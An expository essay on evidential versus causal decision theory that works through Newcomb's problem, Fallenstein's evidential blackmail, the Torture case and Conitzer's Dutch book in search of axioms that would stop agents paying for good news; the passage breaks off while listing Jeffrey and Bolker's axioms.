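# Axioms for decision theory that would stop agents paying for good news

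## Evidential and causal decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. In nearly every version, the agent calculates how well it can expect to do under each available act and takes the act with the highest figure. The versions differ in how they calculate that figure. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. Anyone who can predict what an EDT agent will do can exploit this, because the agent will sometimes pay a great deal for good news, even though the payment does nothing to make the news true. This raises the question of which requirement on rational choice would forbid such payments.

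The question goes back to a November 2014 post by Benya Fallenstein on a website for AI safety research. *Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein 2014) describes a predictor whose honest message gets an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) to hand over $100 million, because paying is a sign that a costly scandal has not happened. A reader, Daniel Dewey, asked under the post: "What axiom(s) for decisions would avoid this general class of exploits?" He wanted conditions on "decisions or decision counterfactuals", meaning either the choices themselves or the what-ifs an agent considers when choosing. Answering him requires the exact rule that EDT agents follow, the rule of its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), and some idea of what an axiom would have to do.

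### Expected utility and conditional probability

The outcome of an act depends on facts the agent is unsure of. Decision theorists divide the possibilities for those facts into mutually exclusive states. They then assign a utility to each pairing of an act with a state, which is a number for how much the agent wants the resulting outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by the probability of the corresponding state.

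The hard part is choosing the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whether or not she studies. The obvious fix is to use conditional probabilities. The probability of a state S given an act A, written Pr(S | A), is Pr(S and A) divided by Pr(A), and is defined when Pr(A) is above zero.

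The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5, and failing with fun at −2. Studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should therefore study, even though not studying is better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails.

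Evidential decision theory (EDT) says to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being performed. Richard Jeffrey, who gave the theory its classic statement in 1965, saw no practical difference between preferring an act and preferring to hear that one had performed it, because "you make the news". Gallow quotes and rejects this reason in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*.

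This works for the student because studying helps her pass. But a conditional probability reflects evidence of any kind, whether or not there is a causal influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. An act can likewise be evidence of something good that it doesn't help cause.

### The two formulas

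To pull evidence and influence apart, Gallow splits each state in two. K is a full description of everything that does not lie causally downstream of the agent's act, and C is a description of what does. Because Pr(K and C | A) equals Pr(K | A) × Pr(C | K and A), the EDT value of an act A becomes:

EDT(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) · Σ_C Pr(C | K and A) · u(K and C and A)

Here u is utility, and each Σ is a sum over the possibilities named beneath it. The inner sum gives the expected utility of A given one possible background K, and the outer sum averages these values over the possible backgrounds. The act therefore enters the formula both as a cause of results, in the inner sum, and as evidence about which background is the real one, in the outer sum.

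CDT weighs an act only by what it brings about, so it keeps the first role and drops the second:

CDT(A) = Σ_K Pr(K) · Σ_C Pr(C | K and A) · u(K and C and A)

The only change is from Pr(K | A) to Pr(K). This version of CDT comes from Brian Skyrms. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) uses the same pair of formulas. We can call what K describes the unaffected facts, Kment's phrase in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* for the facts on which a decision has no causal effect. Whether causal effect is the right test is an important point of dispute.

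The two theories agree when the agent's act gives no evidence about the facts it doesn't affect, because Pr(K | A) then equals Pr(K). This is the case in most ordinary choices.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which evidential and causal decision theory disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses, and the agent knows all this and values money in proportion to the amount.

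Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box.

Under CDT, the agent's choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box, since the predictor filled it or left it empty before the agent chose. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is there. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the CDT agent takes both.

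The value of p depends on the probability the agent assigns to taking one box, because its choice is evidence about the prediction. Gallow points out this dependence, which works out as follows with the present figures.

| Agent's confidence that it will take one box | Probability that the million is there | CDT value of one box | CDT value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
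| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0% | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

A CDT agent compares the two values within each row, and taking both boxes always has the higher value. An EDT agent compares taking one box in the top row with taking both boxes in the bottom row, so its comparison includes two different estimates of how lucky it has already been, as well as the thousand dollars that its choice affects.

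With these prizes, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, which is barely better than a coin toss. Gallow illustrates this with a television game in which the producers' forecasts are 51% reliable and the sure prize is $10,000. EDT values the single door at $510,000 and both doors at $500,000, so an agent who follows it chooses the single door and forgoes the sure $10,000.

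EDT and CDT can also conflict without a predictor. The *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* chapter includes a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two suspects must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, they each serve five years. If both stay silent, they each serve one year. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves eight years. Suppose the partners think alike, so that each is 80% confident that the other will choose as they do. The expected sentence under EDT is then 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for staying silent, so the EDT agent stays silent. The CDT agent confesses, because confessing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the partner does.

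### Lewis's charge, and why Newcomb's problem does not settle it

David Lewis thought that cases of this sort refute EDT. *Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988, a reprint of a 1981 paper) objects that EDT "commends an irrational policy of managing the news", which means choosing an act because it is evidence of something good that it does nothing to bring about. The fault, if it is one, lies in EDT's weight Pr(K | A), which makes an act count as better because of a background it merely indicates.

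The case for taking both boxes is strong. A friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both, whether the box was empty or full. The agent can work out this advice without hearing it, and it seems perverse to act against it.

Even so, the same textbook chapter reports more than fifty years of debate with "no consensus in sight", and Lewis acknowledged that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed with him. An obvious argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. With the 99% predictor, they average $990,000, while two-boxers average $11,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that each one-boxer who found a million could have taken another thousand as well. People who think one-boxing is rational see this reply as assuming the answer.

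Evidentialists have a respectable argument for using Pr(K | A), the weight that Lewis disliked. As Isaacs and Levinstein put it, an agent that wants to know how much utility it would get from an act should look only at worlds where it performs the act, and Pr(K | A) is the probability of K in those worlds. EDT also needs no notion of causation, which philosophers have found hard to define and which Bertrand Russell wanted to drop from philosophy altogether. And if an act is as desirable as the news that one has performed it, an opponent of EDT has to accept that rational agents sometimes pick the less desirable of two available acts.

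Isaacs and Levinstein believe that Lewis was right about EDT, but they add a further reason not to rest the charge on Newcomb's problem, because an agent can one-box without managing the news. Functional decision theory (FDT), which asks what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave this output wherever it is run or predicted, also recommends one-boxing. Its formula has the same shape as CDT's, with the plain Pr(K) outside, but K no longer includes the prediction, because in FDT the prediction depends on the agent's procedure. One-boxing, the verdict Lewis objected to, therefore does not by itself show that a theory manages the news. The charge would be established if EDT gave plainly bad advice in a case where its rivals, including FDT, did not. Fallenstein's exploit is a candidate for such a case.

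A blanket ban on acting for the sake of news would be controversial even among people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Gallow, who sides with Lewis on that problem, thinks CDT goes wrong by discarding too much of what a choice tells the agent. On his view, an agent should disregard news about how good the world already was but heed news about how much its act would improve matters.

### What an axiom is, and how to test one

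An axiom, in Dewey's sense, is a general condition on choosing that does not mention any particular puzzle. Some axioms are conditions on preferences, such as transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Decision theorists have proved, for both EDT and CDT, that if an agent's preferences meet a certain set of such conditions, they fit the theory's expected-utility formula.

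Other axioms are conditions on the counterfactuals an agent uses to evaluate its acts. One can suppose something in more than one way. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, then something, perhaps sabotage, got in the way of using them, since we know Hitler used none. But if Germany had acquired them, Hitler would probably have used them. The first kind of supposing adds a fact to what one already believes, and gives the conditional expectation that EDT uses. The second changes a fact and considers what would have followed, which gives the counterfactual expectation used in many versions of CDT.

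Fusco (2023) sets out two minimal conditions on any such supposition. After supposing an act, the agent must still have a proper probability function, and that function must give the act probability 1. Ordinary conditional probabilities meet both conditions. So does imaging, a technique some causal theorists use, which moves the probability of worlds where the agent does not perform the act to the nearest worlds where it does. An EDT agent about to pay $100 million also meets them, so an axiom on counterfactuals must require more than this to protect the agent.

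A proposed axiom must be judged both by whether it blocks the exploit and by what else it forbids. The student's reasoning about her exam shows why the second criterion matters. Her principle was that if one act does better than another in every state, one should choose it. As an axiom, this would stop the agent from paying, since refusing leaves it $100 million better off whether or not there is a scandal, but it would also forbid studying for exams.

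The natural amendment is to apply the principle only when the agent's choice does not affect which state obtains. The student may then study, because her work affects whether she passes, but the agent must still refuse to pay, because nothing it does affects whether there is a scandal. In Newcomb's problem, however, the amended principle requires taking both boxes if the choice does not affect the prediction, and a committed one-boxer will think that protection against one contrived swindle does not justify this. A follower of FDT can accept the amended principle, deny that the prediction is unaffected, and still take one box.

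## Evidential blackmail, the exploit in question

Fallenstein devised the case with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group. The usual example against EDT concerned a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. Fallenstein had never been comfortable with it, because an artificial agent that knows its own desires could arguably get it right. The two wanted a case where that knowledge wouldn't help the agent.

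### The researcher's message

An EDT agent has made a fortune on the stock market. Rumours are going round about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and the agent gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that forces a resignation and costs the agent $150 million. A researcher has the agent's source code, predicts very well how such agents respond to simple thought experiments, and can find out whether there is a scandal. The agent knows that the researcher is honest and predicts well. The researcher then does the following:

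1. Find out whether there is a scandal.
2. Predict whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a message that asks for it.
3. Send the message if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Otherwise send nothing.

In the message, the researcher explains this procedure, states that one of the two combinations in step 3 holds without saying which, and asks for the money. The researcher did not cause any scandal and does not offer to prevent one, so the $100 million buys nothing.

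In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) named the case "Evidential Blackmail" and made the predictor perfect, which shortens EDT's reasoning. Given that the message has come, if the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An EDT agent therefore pays, because paying is better news.

CDT refuses, since paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. FDT also refuses, but an FDT agent imagines the alternative differently. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) consider what each agent, having refused and suffered the disaster, thinks would have happened if it had paid. The CDT agent thinks that the message would still have come, the disaster would still have happened, and it would have lost the payment as well, so it imagines a perfect predictor making a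 mistake. The FDT agent thinks that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no message, but that the disaster would still have happened. Neither agent thinks paying would have prevented the disaster, so the complaint against EDT doesn't depend on siding with the two-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

### What payers and refusers lose

The disadvantage of being an agent that pays is clearest before the researcher has predicted anything. If the researcher predicts perfectly, there are four possibilities.

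| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays when asked | No message; loses $150 million | Message; pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that refuses when asked | Message; loses $150 million | No message; loses nothing | $0.6 million |

The payer's expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, and the refuser's is 0.004 × $150 million. Both have the same 0.4% chance of a scandal. The researcher can expect to collect the difference, $99.6 million. Selling the same information honestly would bring in far less, because even a warning that let the agent avoid the entire loss would be worth only 0.4% of $150 million, or $600,000.

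An evidentialist can defend paying by comparing only the agents who receive the message. Among them, those who pay lose $100 million and those who refuse lose $150 million, so the payers are better off. But this comparison leaves out most of the refusers. Of a thousand payers, 996 receive the message, and none of them has a scandal. Of a thousand refusers, only 4 receive it, and all of them have a scandal. The other 996 refusers lose nothing. Before any message is sent, an agent's readiness to pay is no evidence about the scandal. The researcher creates the correlation by choosing whom to write to, and an agent following EDT then treats it as a reason to pay.

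The evidentialist's comparison is still appealing. Levinstein and Soares (2020) present counterexamples to both EDT and CDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and they concede that some readers may feel tempted to pay in a case like this one. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) lists this problem with Newcomb's among those that have left decision theorists without a consensus on which theory is right. He also complains that they often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. The table defines performance as the average loss counted from before the prediction, and refusing does much better by that measure. But one can still dispute whether an agent that now holds the message should care about that average.

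### When the predictor can be wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor and call it "a trivial exercise" to swap in a fallible one. With Fallenstein's figures, the exercise has a surprising result. Let r be the chance that the prediction is right, and suppose it is the same for payers and refusers, with or without a scandal. An agent that has received the message then has these two probabilities to compare:

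Pr(scandal | message and refuse) = 0.004r / (0.004r + 0.996(1 − r))

Pr(scandal | message and pay) = 0.004(1 − r) / (0.004(1 − r) + 0.996r)

Under EDT, the decision depends on the difference between the probability of a scandal given refusal and the probability given payment. EDT recommends paying only if that difference, multiplied by the $150 million at stake, exceeds the $100 million price, so the difference must be more than two-thirds. When the predictor is good, the probability given payment is close to zero, so the probability given refusal must itself exceed about two-thirds, which means odds of more than 2 to 1. The prior odds of a scandal are 1 to 249, so the odds given refusal are (1/249) × r/(1 − r), where r is the predictor's accuracy. For these odds to exceed 2, r/(1 − r) must exceed 498, so r must exceed 498/499, or about 99.8%.

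A predictor who is right 99% of the time would not get the $100 million, even from a committed EDT agent, because scandals are so rare that most of the messages reaching refusers would be mistakes. Out of 100,000 refusers, 400 would face a scandal, and 396 of those would get the message. Of the 99,600 with no scandal, 996 would get it because the researcher wrongly expected them to pay. A refuser holding the message would have only a 28% chance of a scandal and an expected loss of about $42.7 million. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance rises to 80% and the expected loss to about $120 million, so the EDT agent pays.

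This protects EDT agents less than it may seem to, because the researcher can lower the price. The 99% predictor could still get nearly $42.7 million, and any predictor who does better than chance could get something. Very high accuracy is also easier to imagine when the agent is a program because, as *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) points out, someone predicting an AI may have access to its source code.

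### The termite letter

Most later discussions use a version with a much smaller price. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to her only if the rumour is false and she will pay $1,000 on getting the letter, or the rumour is true and she won't pay. They call this "XOR Blackmail", after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

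The price is now a thousandth of the loss instead of two-thirds. EDT therefore recommends paying when termites are at least a tenth of a percentage point more likely given refusal than given payment. If the homeowner initially gives termites a 50% chance, a predictor with 50.05% accuracy is enough. The threshold is the same in Newcomb's problem, where the two prizes have the same ratio. If she initially gives termites a 0.4% chance, as the stock-market agent did, the predictor needs about 53% accuracy.

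*Cheating Death in Damascus* calculates the expected value of each policy under FDT. If t is the probability of termites, paying yields −$1,001,000 × t − $1,000 × (1 − t) and refusing yields −$1,000,000 × t, so refusing is $1,000 better whatever t is. This slightly overstates the cost of being a payer, because a perfect predictor sends a payer no letter if there are termites, and she keeps her $1,000. The true difference is $1,000 × (1 − t), which still favours refusing unless termites are certain. Refusers also benefit from the letter, since it gives them a free and reliable warning to call the exterminator.

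Evidential blackmail can also lead an agent to give up things other than money. Fallenstein describes the stock-market case as a variation on an earlier thought experiment, in which someone wakes in the year 2100 and is handed a button whose only effect is to have them and their friends tortured to death. The predictor hands over the button only if humanity has flourished and the person will press it, or if humanity has wiped itself out and the person won't. Someone who follows EDT presses the button, because pressing is a sign that humanity survived.

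Yudkowsky reasonably objects that none of this is blackmail in the usual sense, though the name has stuck. An ordinary blackmailer threatens to do harm unless the victim pays, so paying prevents the harm, and causal agents can be exploited this way too. The termite predictor, by contrast, did not put the termites in the house and will not take them out.

### Four marks of the exploit

Dewey's question was about a whole class of exploits, and a single story about a stock trader doesn't say what belongs to it. Evidential blackmail has four features that together pick it out:

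1. The agent pays willingly. Nobody forces or deceives it, and it makes no mistake in applying its own rule.
2. Whatever the unaffected facts turn out to be, the agent ends up poorer by the price than if it had refused.
3. The other party can foresee the payment and profit from it.
4. Before the prediction, the agent would have preferred to be one that refuses.

The sure loss in the second item distinguishes the exploit from insurance. People buy insurance willingly and insurers expect to profit, but a customer whose house burns down is better off for having paid. In evidential blackmail, an agent who has received the message would be $100 million richer for refusing to pay, whether or not there is a scandal.

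One-boxing in Newcomb's problem also involves a sure loss if one reads the problem causally, since the one-boxer always leaves $1,000 behind. But before the prediction, even a CDT agent would rather be a one-boxer, because one-boxers end up far richer on average. In the discussion under the post, Fallenstein imagines offering such an agent a potion that makes it unable to lift more than one box. The agent would pay for the potion if the offer came before the predictor had examined it, whereas nobody would pay for a potion that made them hand over $100 million to the researcher.

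Newcomb's predictor also makes no profit, but a variant of the termite letter shows that this isn't the difference that matters. Suppose that once a year the predictor puts termites in the house of everyone who is going to refuse, leaves the payers' houses alone, and then writes to them all asking for $1,000. Suppose also that the predictor would do this however people responded. When the letter arrives, the termites are already there or they aren't, so on a causal reading paying is still a sure loss. An EDT agent pays willingly and the predictor profits. Yet a payer loses $1,000 a year and a refuser loses $1,000,000, so anyone choosing in advance would choose to be a payer. This case lacks only one of the four features, the preference for having been a refuser, and it is much less obvious that paying is foolish.

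That preference is also a good test because EDT, CDT and FDT agree about it. Before the prediction, the agent's readiness to pay is one of the causes of what the predictor will do, and it is not yet evidence about the scandal. All three theories therefore give $100.2 million for payers and $0.6 million for refusers. They disagree about sure losses, since a follower of FDT denies that the one-boxer suffers one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that every way of imagining alternatives brings its own notion of one act dominating another, so an appeal to dominance can't settle which theory is right. This disagreement doesn't matter in evidential blackmail, since the scandal is unaffected by the agent's choice under both CDT and FDT.

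### Why it is not a money pump

Fallenstein's post originally presented the case as a way to "money-pump" EDT agents. A money pump, in the usual sense, exploits circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds A, it will pay a small fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has what it started with, minus three fees, and the same trades can be repeated.

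Dewey found the case easier to understand when he stopped thinking of it as a money pump. He could then see why it exposes a particular weakness of EDT and would not work against every decision theory, because an EDT agent wants to manage the news, and "you can get it to pay you a lot for the privilege". Fallenstein admitted to not knowing the exact definition of a money pump and reworded the post. Dewey didn't know it either, but he took the term to mean getting an arbitrary amount of money out of someone, for instance by leading them round a preference loop any number of times.

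Evidential blackmail does not meet that standard. The researcher can never get more than the $150 million the agent is afraid of losing. With a perfect predictor, the same scandal would not work twice, because an agent that has paid is certain that there is no scandal. The researcher would need a new rumour each time, and an agent that anticipated the scheme would block the e-mails, as another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out. A steady supply of rumours could still ruin an agent that did not block them.

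More importantly for Dewey's question, the EDT agent's preferences are transitive at any given moment, because it assigns each act a single number and ranks the acts by those numbers. Before the message arrives, the agent would rather be a refuser, and afterwards it would rather pay. An axiom that only requires preferences to be transitive at each moment allows this change.

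## Paying to dilute bad news when nobody predicts you

Evidential blackmail depends on an extraordinary predictor, and an evidentialist could blame the predictor for the bad result. Isaacs and Levinstein devised a case called Torture, which has no such predictor, to vindicate Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news.

### John and the red light

John's captors have flipped a fair coin in private. If it landed heads, they will eventually let him go unharmed. If it landed tails, they will torture him. Before he finds out, they put him through two rounds of the following:

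1. A light flashes red or green. After tails it has a 90% chance of being red, and after heads a 90% chance of being green.
2. If John sees green, he has nothing to decide. If he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red.
3. The captors erase his memory of the round.

John sees red. He doesn't know which round he is in, but he is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red. He cares a little about money and much more about torture.

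If John refuses to pay, a red light means a 90% chance of tails. If he pays, the lights in the two rounds must be either red-red or green-red. With red-red, the chance of tails is still 90%, because the second light was bound to be red and only the first carries information. With green-red, the two lights cancel out and the chance is 50%. John can't tell which sequence he is in, so his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore better news, so under EDT he should pay.

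Under both CDT and FDT, John should keep his dollar, since nothing he does influences the coin. EDT agents also pay to avoid information in a variant of Newcomb's problem, but there the payment protects a later choice, whereas no later choice depends on John's payment.

### The calculation, and a dispute it has to avoid

The argument assumes that a John who refuses should be 90% confident of tails when he sees red. The Relevance Limiting Thesis, named by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, implies otherwise. It holds that beliefs about what the world is like should change only in response to evidence about what the world is like, not evidence about where or when one is in it. On this view, when John sees red, he learns only that he sees red at least once, which rules out green-green and nothing else.

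The chance of at least one red light is 1 − ½ × 0.81 − ½ × 0.01 = 0.59. Paying doesn't change it, because John can pay only after a red light. The chance of tails together with at least one red light is ½ × (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.495 if he refuses and ½ × (0.9 + 0.09) = 0.495 if he pays. The probability of torture is therefore 0.495/0.59, or about 84%, whether or not he pays. Since paying the dollar gives him no good news, John refuses under EDT.

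Most philosophers who work on such cases reject the thesis, and it has odd results. Suppose the device replaces each green flash with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. Seeing green ought to favour heads, but the thesis implies that no flash gives John any evidence, because he is certain to see both colours at some point.

Isaacs and Levinstein can avoid this dispute by changing the lights. A second fair coin decides whether the light is bright in round 1 and dim in round 2, or the other way round. John can no longer have the same experience twice, so "I see dim red now" and "I see dim red at some point" rule out the same possibilities. All the major views about such beliefs then give the same answer.

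Say the light is dim red. If John pays whenever he sees red, he can reach this point in three ways:

| How John comes to see dim red | Chance after tails | Chance after heads |
|---|---|---|
| The dim light comes first and is red | ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 | ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Bright red comes first, he pays, and the dim light has to be red | ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 | ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Bright green comes first and the dim light is red anyway | ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 | ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 |
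| Total | 0.945 | 0.145 |

If John refuses, dim red has a 0.9 chance after tails and a 0.1 chance after heads. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the probability of torture given dim red is 0.9. Rigging the device turns as many green lights red after heads as after tails, which raises the two chances by 0.045 each, to 0.945 and 0.145. The probability of tails with dim red is then 0.945/2 = 0.4725, and the probability of dim red overall is (0.945 + 0.145)/2 = 0.545. The probability of torture given dim red is therefore 0.4725/0.545, or about 0.867. It falls because adding the same amount to 0.9 and 0.1 brings the odds closer to even.

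The difference is 3.3 percentage points. A payer who sees dim red will usually pay in both rounds, at an expected cost of about $1.92. EDT therefore recommends paying if escaping certain torture is worth more than about $58 to John. The captors could charge far more than a dollar.

Isaacs and Levinstein remark in passing that John would rather pay on every red light than on only the bright ones or only the dim ones. This seems to be a mistake. If he paid only on bright red, then on seeing dim red his probability of torture would still be 0.867, and he would keep his dollar in that round. The good news comes entirely from what he may have done in the other round, and paying now is only a sign of that. The case therefore depends on John being sure that he treats bright and dim red alike.

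They make a similar point with their own analogy. Suppose a company predicts your migraines and warns you the day before each one. For an extra fee, it will send you false warnings at random, so that a warning is weaker evidence of a migraine. EDT wouldn't pay this fee, since you will have as many migraines either way. But if a warning has just arrived, you would be glad to learn that you had paid the fee last month. Because John's captors erase his memory, paying now is evidence that he has already paid.

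The same problem arises without memory loss if John has a twin and both are sure that they will choose alike. Examining his own desires before choosing wouldn't help John, because the choice itself is the evidence.

### Do payers come out ahead?

The argument that one-boxers end up richer is often put to causal theorists as the question "Why ain'cha rich?" *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) sets out Arif Ahmed and Huw Price's version, which adds that everybody can see this in advance and concludes that CDT is committed to the foreseeably worse option.

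Isaacs and Levinstein reverse the argument by pointing out that the captors torture payers exactly as often as refusers, and payers also lose money. Before the first light, both have a 50% chance of torture, but a payer can expect to spend about $1.09 over the two rounds. Torture does follow a smaller share of the red lights that payers see, as an evidentialist may answer, but only because paying causes them to see more red lights. If we count people instead of lights, the captors torture about 84% of those who see red at least once, whether or not they pay.

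Weatherson describes a game that suggests caution about how much this proves. A player sees a coin toss and says "up" or "down", and a demon who has predicted the player's strategy then guesses how the coin landed. After heads, "up" is always better. After tails, EDT favours "down", since players who say "down" get 44 and players who say "up" average 34. But answering differently after heads and tails tells the demon how the coin landed, so the EDT player has no chance of winning a prize of 400 after heads. She averages 42 over the whole game. A follower of Gallow's version of CDT says "up" both times, so the demon has to guess at random, and the player averages 127.

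If the prize of 400 is cut below 60, EDT does better, although neither theory's advice changes. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use the argument from riches, but he says explicitly that his game is no argument against EDT. So Isaacs and Levinstein have removed a defence of EDT but haven't refuted it. The stronger objection to paying is that John's dollar changes nothing he cares about, however the coin landed.

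### What counts as playing the ostrich

Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Ahmed discussed this complaint in *Evidential Decision Theory* before Isaacs and Levinstein published their case. According to them, he distinguishes several senses of "ostrich-like". Every standard decision theory is ostrich-like in some of these senses, and even EDT is not in others. Ahmed prefers to keep the word for theories that would have an agent alter its beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic.

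EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because it uses the agent's current probabilities conditional on taking the pill, and taking a pill of this kind is no evidence that things are going well. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed about this. But they object that John pays to corrupt a signal, whatever we call it.

That verdict wouldn't surprise Ahmed. He lists recommending options that "scramble their own signals of bad news" as a distinctive feature of EDT, and he finds this defensible. So Torture may not change a committed evidentialist's mind. But it makes evidentialism harder to hold than one-boxing does, because one-boxers can point to their winnings.

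### Conitzer's bets

A related argument against EDT uses ordinary bets. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time and that together guarantee a loss.

His case is a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the original, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday, with no memory of having woken before. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" say 1/3. Christopher Hitchcock found a Dutch book against halfers in 2004, but a halfer who follows EDT escapes it. She reckons that she would make the losing bet twice after tails, so she turns it down. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) still defends the halfer position in this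 way, arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

In Conitzer's variant, Beauty wakes on both days and sees the colour of her room. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. Another makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. A bookie offers her two bets:

- **Bet 1**, once, before the experiment: it costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey".
- **Bet 2**, every time she wakes in a white or black room: it costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin lands "opposite".

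| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +22 | −20 |
| Bet 2 | −24 (offered once) | +18 (offered twice, +9 each time) |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Bet 1 has an expected payout of 21, so Beauty accepts it under both EDT and CDT. If she wakes in a white room, it is equally likely to be Monday with grey to follow, Monday with black to follow, or Tuesday after black, so "opposite" has a probability of 2/3. Under CDT, bet 2 has an expected payout of 2/3 × 33 = 22, less than its price of 24, so she refuses it.

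Under EDT, accepting in the white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in the black room, because the two situations differ only in colour. She therefore expects to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, and accepts. She reasons the same way in the black room, so she loses 2 whatever happens.

Halfers and thirders agree about these probabilities, so Beauty's beliefs don't seem to be the problem. Judged in advance, always taking bet 2 loses 3 on average. It looks profitable from inside the white room because Beauty counts her winnings in black rooms but not her losses there. A black-room bet loses only when black is followed by grey, and seeing white has ruled that sequence out.

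Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. The bets still work if Beauty is only 99% sure that she would choose the same way in both rooms. The bookie needs no information that Beauty lacks, and she could know his whole scheme beforehand and still lose. Conitzer also gives a version with two Beauties who share a bank account and have no memory loss, though he admits that a sure loss for two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss for one.

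CDT may not be immune to Dutch books either, so immunity may not be a convenient choice for the missing axiom. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a Dutch book against causal theorists who are thirders, in a generalised Sleeping Beauty case. Combined with Hitchcock's Dutch book against causal halfers, it gives an argument against CDT itself. It is hard to separate what an agent should believe about its own location from how it should choose, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, look for beliefs that would make CDT agree with the plan that was best in advance.

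### What this means for an axiom

Conitzer doubts that his argument applies when a choice is evidence about the environment, such as a demon's forecast, and suggests that evidentialists might fall back on a version of EDT restricted to those cases. An agent who stopped treating its choices as evidence about its other choices would escape his bets but still pay Fallenstein's researcher. An axiom that only guards against predictors is also too narrow, because an agent who learned to disregard them would keep the $100 million but still pay John's captors and accept Conitzer's bets.

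The amended dominance principle, which forbids an act that does worse in every state the agent can't affect, covers both the researcher and the captors. But it doesn't stop Beauty from taking bet 2, since that bet wins 9 if the second coin lands "opposite", and only the bets together guarantee a loss. To protect her, an axiom would have to constrain her choices jointly across the situations she might face, including those her present evidence has ruled out.

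## The standard axioms, and a causal axiom added to them

The best-known sets of axioms for rational preference are Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's, Leonard Savage's and James Joyce's. An agent can satisfy any of these sets and still pay the researcher $100 million, so none of them gives Dewey his answer without a further principle.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent has preferences about propositions, and its own acts are propositions like any others. The agent ranks them by how glad it would be to learn that they were true. The ranking leaves out anything the agent is certain is false, and the theory assumes that one can always divide what remains into finer possibilities. The axioms are:

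- Ordering: of any two propositions, the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and its preferences are transitive.
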